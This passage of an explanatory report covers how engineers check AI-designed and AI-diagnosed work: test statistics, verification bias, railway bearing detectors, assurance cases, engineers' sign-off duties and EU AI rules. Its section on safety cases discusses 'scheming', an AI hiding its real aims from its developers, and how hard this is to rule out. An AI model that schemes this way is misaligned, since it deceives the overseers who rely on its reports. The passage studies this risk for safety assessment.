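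The 3/n rule also requires trials that are independent and resemble real use. Observing one bridge on 30,000 calm days is closer to repeating one trial than to running 30,000 independent ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyses cases in which one failure changes the chance of another.

If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. A team should decide beforehand which of these tests it will run. A design with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If the team responds to a single failure by extending the test to 47,000 trials, the design's total chance of passing rises to 7.6 per cent. If the team instead repairs the design, the count of failure-free trials strictly starts again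 from zero, unless there is good reason to think the repair did no harm.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a design before testing it, and several researchers have responded to the classic papers by including that knowledge in the calculation. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask how far self-driving cars must drive without a fatal accident to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. The human rate in their example is 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, so the 3/n rule requires 275 million miles.

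Now suppose that assessors are already confident, with probability θ, that the cars meet a much stricter goal ε, a hundredth of the human rate p. The method makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with this belief. If the cars meet the goal, they only just meet it, and if they miss it, their failure rate is just above p. Clean miles then multiply the odds in the cars' favour by about e<sup>n(p − ε)</sup>, and reaching odds of 19 to 1 takes

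n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

This gives 69 million miles when θ is 90 per cent. When θ is 10 per cent it gives 476 million, which is more than the 3/n rule requires. The two methods require the same mileage when θ is about 49 per cent.

The saving therefore depends on having strong evidence before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a stop. For an AI-designed controller, a proof about its fallback would count as such evidence, but the AI's own assurance would not. The method also can't support a claim stricter than ε, however many clean miles the car drives.

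Software updates can quickly reduce the saving in test miles. Suppose a company replaces software that has driven 69 million clean miles. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99 per cent confident, it needs 19 million, and if they are 80 per cent confident, it needs 170 million. The same problem arises when a car moves to a new place. In an example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a car had handled 200 traffic scenarios safely in its new surroundings. Adding 1,000 safe scenarios from its old surroundings raised confidence from 84 per cent to only about 90 per cent, and more old evidence would have added little.

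Some statisticians object to deliberately pessimistic estimates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative", because cautious bounds can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose an engineer has to choose between an old valve with a known failure rate of 1 in 500 and a new one with no failures in 300 trials. The upper bound for the new valve is 1 in 100, and comparing that with the old valve's actual rate would favour the old one even if everything else known about the new valve suggests that it is better. A best estimate is more useful for this choice, while a bound is more useful for deciding whether a single design is safe enough to use at all.

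Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use prior evidence to explain how aircraft software gets approved despite the 3/n rule. If f is the probability that the software has no dangerous faults at all, and q is its chance of failing on each flight if it does have one, then the probability of n flights without a failure is

f + (1 − f)(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

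The first term stays the same however many flights there are. If careful development justifies an f of 99 per cent, the software has at least a 99 per cent chance of never failing dangerously. To guard against the other 1 per cent, regulators need evidence from flying. About 1,000 test flights can't support a prediction for the 100 million or more flights an aircraft type may make, but they may support one for a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six.

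Rushby and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and propose asking certifiers whether they find it plausible. Passengers on the early flights take part in the test, which is easier to justify when f is high. A high f is harder to justify for a design that no one understands. A single bridge also has no fleet to enlarge, though a city could first use a new joint on a few small footbridges.

### What happens when only flagged machines are opened

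Engineers usually get physical evidence about a diagnosis by opening the machine, and they mostly open machines the AI has flagged. Suppose a plant has 1,000 bearings, of which 100 are faulty.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the crew opens only the 80 flagged bearings, it finds that 60 are faulty, so the AI's precision is 75 per cent. The plant's records then contain 20 false alarms but no misses, because nobody has opened the unflagged bearings. The AI caught 60 per cent of the faults, and the other 40 per cent are in those unopened bearings.

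To estimate the share of faults the AI caught, the crew can open a random tenth of the unflagged bearings. Among those 92, it should find about 4 faulty ones. Each represents ten, so about 40 faults went unflagged, and the estimated share caught is 60/(60 + 40), or 60 per cent. But finding only 4 in 92 is compatible with anywhere from about 11 to 99 missed faults, which puts the share caught between roughly 38 and 85 per cent. Even if the crew found no faults among the 92, the 3/n rule would allow a fault rate of up to 3/92, or about 30 missed faults, so the AI might have caught only two thirds of the faults.

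Medical researchers call the problem verification bias, because doctors mostly perform the decisive test on patients whose first result was abnormal. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54 per cent of 112 studies in major journals. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan was abnormal in 100 of them, and biopsies of 75 found 50 cancers. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 had biopsies, which found 5 cancers. Counting only the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 per cent. Scaling each group up to its full size gives

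(100 × 50/75) / (100 × 50/75 + 400 × 5/40) = 57 per cent.

The corrected figure depends heavily on how many cancers the 40 biopsies found. It would have been 77 per cent if they had found 2 and 87 per cent if they had found 1.

The correction assumes that, within each group, whether a bearing is opened does not depend on whether it is faulty. Mechanics can easily break this assumption by opening the unflagged bearings that sound rough. If they find 12 faults among 92 bearings chosen that way, the formula gives 120 missed faults and a detection rate of only 33 per cent, which is too low. Opening the machines that are easiest to reach may make the detection rate look too high if those machines are also the best maintained.

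The inspection has to be equally thorough for flagged and unflagged cases. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the bias that arises when the two groups get different decisive tests. If the crew dismantles flagged bearings but only spins the others by hand, and spinning reveals half of the faults, the crew will find 2 of the 4 faults in the unflagged bearings and estimate that the AI catches 75 per cent of all faults.

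A plant can estimate the number of missed faults more accurately, with the same number of openings, by sampling doubtful cases at a higher rate. Suppose 120 of the 920 unflagged bearings scored just below the alarm level and 30 of them are faulty, while only 10 of the other 800 are. Opening 46 at random from each group and scaling up each result separately, instead of opening 92 at random from all 920, cuts the typical error in the estimate from about 19 to about 14.

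### Railway bearings that were taken apart

American railways have checked an automated diagnosis system in this way. The system, which predates modern AI, uses microphones beside the track to record passing trains and software to pick out the sounds of damaged wheel bearings. In 2002, railways and bearing manufacturers dismantled 186 bearings that it had flagged. TTCI (2003), the railway research company that developed the detector, reports that 180 of them, or 97 per cent, had a defect that a repair shop would reject. Most of these bearings were not in immediate danger of failing.

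The inspectors had opened only flagged bearings, so the 97 per cent figure measures precision and does not show how many defective bearings the detectors missed. Walker, Cline and colleagues (2007), in *Acoustic Bearing Detectors and Bearing Failures*, looked up the detector records of bearings that had overheated or seized in service. Of 92 such bearings that had passed a detector at least 24 times in the previous year, 55 per cent had never triggered an alarm. Only 13 per cent had triggered the most serious alarm, which the company had added in 2005.

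The two results are compatible, partly because they concern different things. The detector was good at finding damaged surfaces, but many bearings overheat for other reasons, such as a loose fit or a defective wheel. Walker and colleagues estimated that about 35 per cent of such failures came from kinds of damage that an acoustic detector should pick up. The detectors also raised about 8,200 new alarms a month, when only about 360 bearings a month were overheating or seizing. A railway that wanted to prevent breakdowns had to validate the specification as well as the detector, because the bearings with defects are not necessarily the ones that will soon fail.

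The industry's validation rule at the time covered only flagged bearings. Inspectors had to open at least 50 that had triggered the serious alarm and find serious damage in 90 per cent of them, so a detector that flagged only the worst bearing in a thousand could have passed. An earlier experiment was better suited to measuring missed defects. In July 1999, researchers ran a blind test with bearings whose defects they already knew (Federal Railroad Administration, 2000). They used eight railcars fitted with both good and defective bearings, according to the agency's full report. Like planted faults in a design review, those defects were of kinds that people had thought to include.

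Railways could have opened some unflagged bearings with little extra work. Removing a flagged bearing means taking off the whole wheelset, so the bearing at the other end of the axle comes off too. TTCI found that some of these second bearings were also defective. They aren't a random sample, since both bearings have travelled the same miles under the same car, but opening them would have given an early hint of what the detector was missing.

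### When no diagnosis is certain

Sometimes even opening the machine doesn't show whether a diagnosis is correct, as when an intermittent electrical fault disappears on the bench. Engineers can still estimate accuracy from how often several diagnostic methods agree, if the methods' errors are independent.

Suppose three methods each label the same machines faulty or sound. If each is equally accurate on faulty and sound machines, and aᵢ is the accuracy of method i, let uᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1. This is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Two methods agree when both are right or both are wrong, and it follows that

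2 × (agreement rate of methods 1 and 2) − 1 = u₁u₂.

Three methods give three such equations for three unknowns. If methods 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of machines, 1 and 3 on 70 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 65 per cent, the products u₁u₂, u₁u₃ and u₂u₃ are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Then u₁ = √(0.48 × 0.40/0.30) = 0.8, so method 1 is right 90 per cent of the time, even though nobody knows the true state of any machine.

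The result is very sensitive to shared mistakes. Suppose methods 1 and 2 are AI systems trained on the same maintenance records, and they agree on 85 per cent of machines because they make some of the same errors. The calculation now gives method 1 an accuracy of 98 per cent, when its true accuracy is still 90 per cent. This error can't be detected from the agreement rates alone, since three equations can always fit three unknowns. Methods that work on different physical principles, such as vibration, oil analysis and electrical current, are less likely to share mistakes, though they may all miss the same small fault.

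The rate at which two methods agree isn't enough to determine the accuracy of each. Siu Hui and Steven Walter showed in 1980 that two methods are enough to estimate both accuracies if engineers apply them to two groups of machines with different fault rates, such as an old plant and a new one. Their approach allows a method's accuracy to differ between faulty and sound machines. It requires the methods to make errors independently and each method's accuracy to be the same in both plants. An AI trained mostly on data from the old plant could easily break that last condition.

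### Monitoring in service

Once a plant acts on an AI's diagnoses, its failure records become misleading. If the crew replaces every flagged bearing, only bearings the AI didn't flag can fail, so even an excellent system will appear to miss every failure. Walker and colleagues therefore excluded bearings that had passed detectors on a railway that already used them to manage its fleet. This exclusion was the main reason their sample shrank from 384 failed bearings to 92.

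The same difficulty arises when a self-driving car's safety monitor brakes and no accident follows, because the car might have been safe without braking. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how assessors can use data recorded before the intervention to simulate what would have happened without it, though the answer depends on the simulation. A plant can check a diagnosis more easily, by dismantling the bearing it has just removed.

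The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who know that a failure occurred, but not whether it was a false alarm or a miss, can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously. For each diagnosis, a plant should record the version of the AI, the sensor readings, what the crew did and what the crew found inside the equipment.

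A second kind of sensor can reveal misses between inspections. In a bearing test described in the Acoustical Society of America's *Mitigating Train Derailments Through Proactive Condition Monitoring of Rolling Stock*, vibration rose above the limit for healthy bearings after 730 hours, while the temperature stayed normal. When the researchers opened the bearing, they found severe damage. A plant that monitored only temperature would have counted the bearing as healthy. Machines on which two sensors disagree are good candidates for inspection, but the crew should keep those results separate from the random sample, because including them would inflate the estimate of misses.

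The crew also needs to keep drawing new random samples, because a new lubricant, a different supplier or a software update can change how often the AI is right, and even a large inspection from two years ago won't reveal that change. Opening 92 bearings over a year means about eight a month. The crew can save some of the cost by choosing machines that have already stopped, as long as they stopped for reasons unrelated to the bearings.

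## Deciding whether to accept the answer and who is responsible

Some doubt about the AI's answer will remain no matter how many machines a crew opens to check it, and somebody still has to decide. That person can accept the answer, accept it with limits on its use, ask for more evidence, or choose a proven design. The choice depends on how likely a hidden defect is and how much harm it would do.

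### Weighing the gain against the loss

Suppose an AI designs a part for a factory where a failure would cost money but injure nobody. Compared with a proven design, the new part gains its owner $2 million if it is sound and loses $50 million if it has a hidden defect. If p is the chance of a defect, the expected gain in millions of dollars is

2(1 − p) − 50p = 2 − 52p.

Accepting the part gains money on average only if p is below 2/52, or about 3.8 per cent. If the engineers put p at 10 per cent, accepting it would lose $3.2 million on average, so the owner should choose the proven design.

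A test can change the decision, depending on how many defective designs it catches. Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of defective designs and never rejects a sound one. Out of 1,000 designs like this one, all 900 sound ones would pass, along with 20 of the 100 defective ones. The chance of a defect after a pass is therefore 20/920, or 2.2 per cent, and the owner should accept the part. If the test catches only half of the defective designs, 50 of them pass. The chance of a defect is then 50/950, or 5.3 per cent, and the owner should refuse the part even though it passed.

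| Evidence | Chance of a defect | Expected gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | −$3.2 million |
| Passed a test that catches half of defects | 5.3% | −$0.7 million |
| Passed two such tests with independent misses | 2.7% | +$0.6 million |
| Passed a test that catches 80% of defects | 2.2% | +$0.9 million |

The weaker test isn't worth buying on its own, because the owner would refuse the part whatever the result. The stronger test is worth up to $0.8 million, the 92 per cent chance of a pass multiplied by the expected gain from accepting a part that passes. Two weak tests are enough to justify accepting the part if they miss different defects, but if they miss the same ones, the chance of a defect stays at 5.3 per cent after the second pass.

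Engineers rarely know either input well. If p starts at 10 per cent, the test has to catch at least 64 per cent of defects to justify accepting the part. If the test catches 80 per cent, p has to start below about 17 per cent. For a familiar kind of part, engineers can estimate both figures from past designs and planted defects. For a shape unlike anything in the firm's records, they may be unable to tell whether the test catches 50 or 80 per cent of possible defects. They should then ask for more evidence about the test before relying on a pass.

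Limiting how the part is used reduces the loss if it is defective. If the owner fits it to only one production line and keeps a spare of the old design beside it, a defect might cost $10 million and a sound part might gain $1 million. The part is then worth accepting if p is below 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. A pass on the weaker test would justify this restricted use but not full use.

### When a defect could kill

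Expected value is a reasonable rule for the factory because the owner receives the gain and bears the loss. With a footbridge, the city saves the money but pedestrians bear the risk. A 2.2 per cent chance of a defect means that about one in 46 accepted designs is defective, and no saving on the other 45 compensates the people who use the defective bridge.

Where lives are at stake, it makes more sense to set a maximum chance of a dangerous defect first, and then compare costs only among designs that meet it. Suppose the maximum is 1 in 10,000 and the engineers again start with a 10 per cent chance that the design is defective. A test that never rejects sound designs would have to catch 99.9 per cent of defective ones. By the rule of three, the engineers would have to try the test on more than 3,000 known defects, without a single miss, to show that it is this good. No affordable test will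 bring a design that starts at 10 per cent below the maximum, so the engineers need a better reason to trust it before testing begins, or a different design.

A strict maximum risk can also lead to more deaths if engineers apply it only to the new design. Suppose the valve already in use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal defect and the AI's valve has a 1 in 5,000 chance. If both exceed the maximum, rejecting the new valve would leave people with the more dangerous one.

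### Setting out the evidence in an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, together with the evidence for it and the conditions under which it holds. When the subject is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that such cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that the argument has to be defensible, so its author has to explain why good test results support the claim, not just present them.

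The main claim about the AI-designed footbridge joint might be that it is acceptably safe for five years if the crowd is no larger than specified, the temperature stays above −20 °C, and the joint is inspected every spring. That claim depends on at least five others.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The specified load covers any real crowd | Counts on similar bridges | A festival nobody planned for |
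| The joint carries that load | Samples tested with the parts around them; a separate calculation from the drawings | A rig that holds the joint more firmly than the bridge does |
| No crack will become dangerous within five years | A proof load; crack growth measured in salt water | A crack that the proof load didn't pull open |
| Inspectors will notice damage before the joint fails | Trial inspections of joints with known cracks | Damage inside a closed pocket |
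| The joint has no other way to fail | Knowledge of how it carries load; the record of similar joints | A shape for which neither exists |

The third row shows why the time limit matters. After a proof load of 1.5 times the service load, a crack needs at least 22 years to become dangerous at the assumed growth rate. The five-year claim would therefore hold even if cracks grew four times as fast, but the same proof load can't support a fifty-year claim.

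### Where the case weakens when nobody understands the design

The last row is the hardest to support when nobody understands the design. Engineers know how the load passes through an ordinary joint, and they have investigated decades of failures in similar joints. For an unfamiliar shape, reviewers can list only the failures they manage to imagine.

Strong evidence for the other claims can't make up for this. If each of the first four claims has a 0.5 per cent chance of being false, together they contribute at most 2 percentage points to the total chance of error. Even under the factory owner's 3.8 per cent limit, which is far too lenient for a bridge, the last claim could have no more than a 1.8 per cent chance of being false. A reviewer who can't explain the joint has little basis for an estimate that low.

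The lack of understanding affects the other rows too. The test team may not know which direction of loading is worst, so it may load its samples in the wrong one. The case can also stop being valid without anyone noticing. If a contractor drills a small hole for a lighting cable, the designer of an ordinary joint can usually say whether the hole matters, but for the AI's joint, the city might have to repeat the tests.

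Developers of advanced AI systems face a larger version of this problem when they try to show that a whole system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out a safety argument with four main claims: an AI agent has become good at debate, this skill makes it mostly honest, it will stay about as honest once deployed, and the setting where it is used can tolerate some errors. The argument would be compelling only if researchers solved several open problems, so for now it shows what evidence is missing.

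*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* estimates how far the evidence falls short for one danger, *scheming*, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers. If all the evidence looked quite favourable, the author could imagine putting the chance of scheming at about 3 per cent, but sees only about a 15 per cent chance of reaching an estimate that low. Getting from 3 per cent to a 0.25 per cent risk of catastrophe would take further evidence that favours safety by 13 to 1. In the factory example, a test would provide evidence that strong if it caught about 92 per cent of defects and never rejected a sound item. Nobody has shown that such a test exists for scheming. These figures are one person's judgement, but the difficulty would remain even if they were several times too high.

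A case that can't yet be completed can still be worth writing. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* quotes Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers. Clymer's example is a fault too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use, which someone working through a list of test scores could easily overlook. The essay also warns that someone assigned to argue for safety may stop looking for danger. An engineering firm can reduce this risk by paying someone outside the project to write the case against the joint, and that person could start with the last row of the table.

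### Who has to answer for the result

An organisation can't pass responsibility to its AI. Li and colleagues, in their work on human judgement in autonomous systems, describe how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a discount after the trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a tribunal rejected the argument. Li and colleagues add that whoever signs off on an AI's work needs evidence, time and the power to act. An engineer with ten minutes and no authority to delay the project does not have enough of any of these.

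In the United States, a licensed engineer may seal a design only if they had *responsible charge* of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers defines this as being actively involved from conception to completion and making or supervising the engineering decisions. Reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design doesn't count.

NSPE's ethics board applied this definition to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In the case it considered, an experienced engineer used an unfamiliar AI tool to design changes to groundwater infrastructure, gave the plans a cursory review and sealed them. The client found misaligned dimensions, and the plans lacked safety features required by local rules. The board ruled that the engineer could ethically use the tool but acted unethically by sealing its output without responsible charge. It compared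 proper use of AI to supervising an intern, which means setting constraints, challenging the proposals and understanding the result. It found that engineers have no general duty to tell clients about AI use unless the contract requires it, but advised them to consider doing so when the AI's part is significant.

This ruling is about ethics, but the legal position depends on state licensing rules. The North Carolina licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) are stricter than the ruling. A licensee has to verify the data that goes into the AI, keep records of inputs and outputs, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. The board also advises licensees not to use AI for projects outside their established competence.

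The *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024) from ACEC, an association of US engineering firms, are looser. They suggest that a qualified employee or consultant validate AI output and that the person in responsible charge review it independently. NSPE (2023) would also hold people who design, develop or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to the standards of licensed engineers. This is a policy position, so an engineer who seals a drawing today can't assume that the AI's developer shares the responsibility.

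For unusual structures, a second organisation may have to check the work too. The British standard for approving highway structures, CG 300, sorts designs by complexity and requires a separate organisation to check those in the highest category. An unusual-looking AI-designed bridge deck would probably fall into that category. The second organisation should start from the original drawings, as in any independent recalculation.

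### What European regulators require

European rules on AI mostly cover systems that run inside a product or monitor it. An AI-designed bracket contains no AI itself, so it has to pass the same approval as any other bracket. A learned model that helps fly an aircraft or monitors a pressure vessel is different because it can still make mistakes after approval.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that the specifications prepare the industry for AI that assists people or works alongside them, and that a second proposal would adapt them to particular areas of aviation. By September 2026 the agency was moving towards those requirements, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).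 Developers following EASA's approach have to define the operating conditions for the learned part of a system, much as the joint's assurance case includes a crowd and a temperature.

Outside aviation, the main law is the EU's AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a *safety component* of a regulated product that requires outside assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an AI that detects wear in parts whose failure could hurt people. An AI that only improves efficiency doesn't usually count, but it does if its failure would endanger people or property. A program that adjusts a gas burner to save fuel could be a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

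The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties and moved machinery to a separate route:

| AI system | How the high-risk requirements apply | From |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk by its use, such as protecting critical infrastructure | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of pressure equipment or a lift | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
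| Safety component of machinery | Through new rules under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in aviation | Through aviation rules, which must take the requirements into account | When those rules apply |

A system already on the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Because the exemption covers new units of an old model, a plant could buy a diagnostic system in 2029 that has never had to meet the requirements. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

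According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets human overseers understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act requires two people to verify a result separately only for certain biometric identifications, so it does not require a second check of an engineering design or diagnosis.

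Making people aware of automation bias does little to reduce it. In the programming experiment with silent errors, most attempts failed despite a warning about the supplied tests. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the plant decides how many alarms one person must judge per hour. Counting how many deliberately inserted faults that person catches would be a better measure of oversight than a training record.

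### May an engineer sign for a design nobody can explain?

The North Carolina guidelines come closest to barring engineers from signing such designs, because under them the licensee is expected to understand the AI's results fully and be able to reproduce them. It isn't obvious what reproducing a result means for designs like the radio chips. An engineer could recalculate a chip's performance with conventional software but could not have arrived at its layout by hand. The engineer could therefore sign if recalculation is enough, but nobody could sign if the engineer has to derive the design.

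Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that oversight is meaningful only if the overseer understands the system well enough to detect its failures, which includes understanding how its parts interact and how it responds to change. Without that understanding, a person who approves the output may only make an automated process look supervised.

The opposing view is that engineers have always relied on things they couldn't explain, provided they had measured them. August Wöhler's tests on railway axles in the 1850s and 1860s gave engineers safe stress levels decades before anyone could explain how metal fatigues. Chip designers approve networks of gates that nobody can read, because a proof shows that the networks match the approved description. Article 14 is also compatible with this view, since it calls for people to understand what a system can and can't do but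 doesn't require an explanation of every output.

The permissive view seems right when a direct test or a proof covers the whole claim. Refusing to sign for a measured amplifier because its shape is baffling would protect nobody. The view is much weaker for the footbridge joint, where engineers need an explanation to judge whether five years of good readings are evidence about the next forty-five. Wöhler derived his limits from many axles of a familiar kind, whereas the city has only one joint, and its design is new.

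An engineer who signs should be able to explain the evidence for the design, even if they can't explain the design itself. For the joint, that means stating which loads the team tested, which failures it looked for, and when the approval expires. The engineer should also state that nobody knows why the shape works. A licensing board may decide that this statement doesn't meet the standard for responsible charge, so the engineer should ask the board before the city orders the steel.
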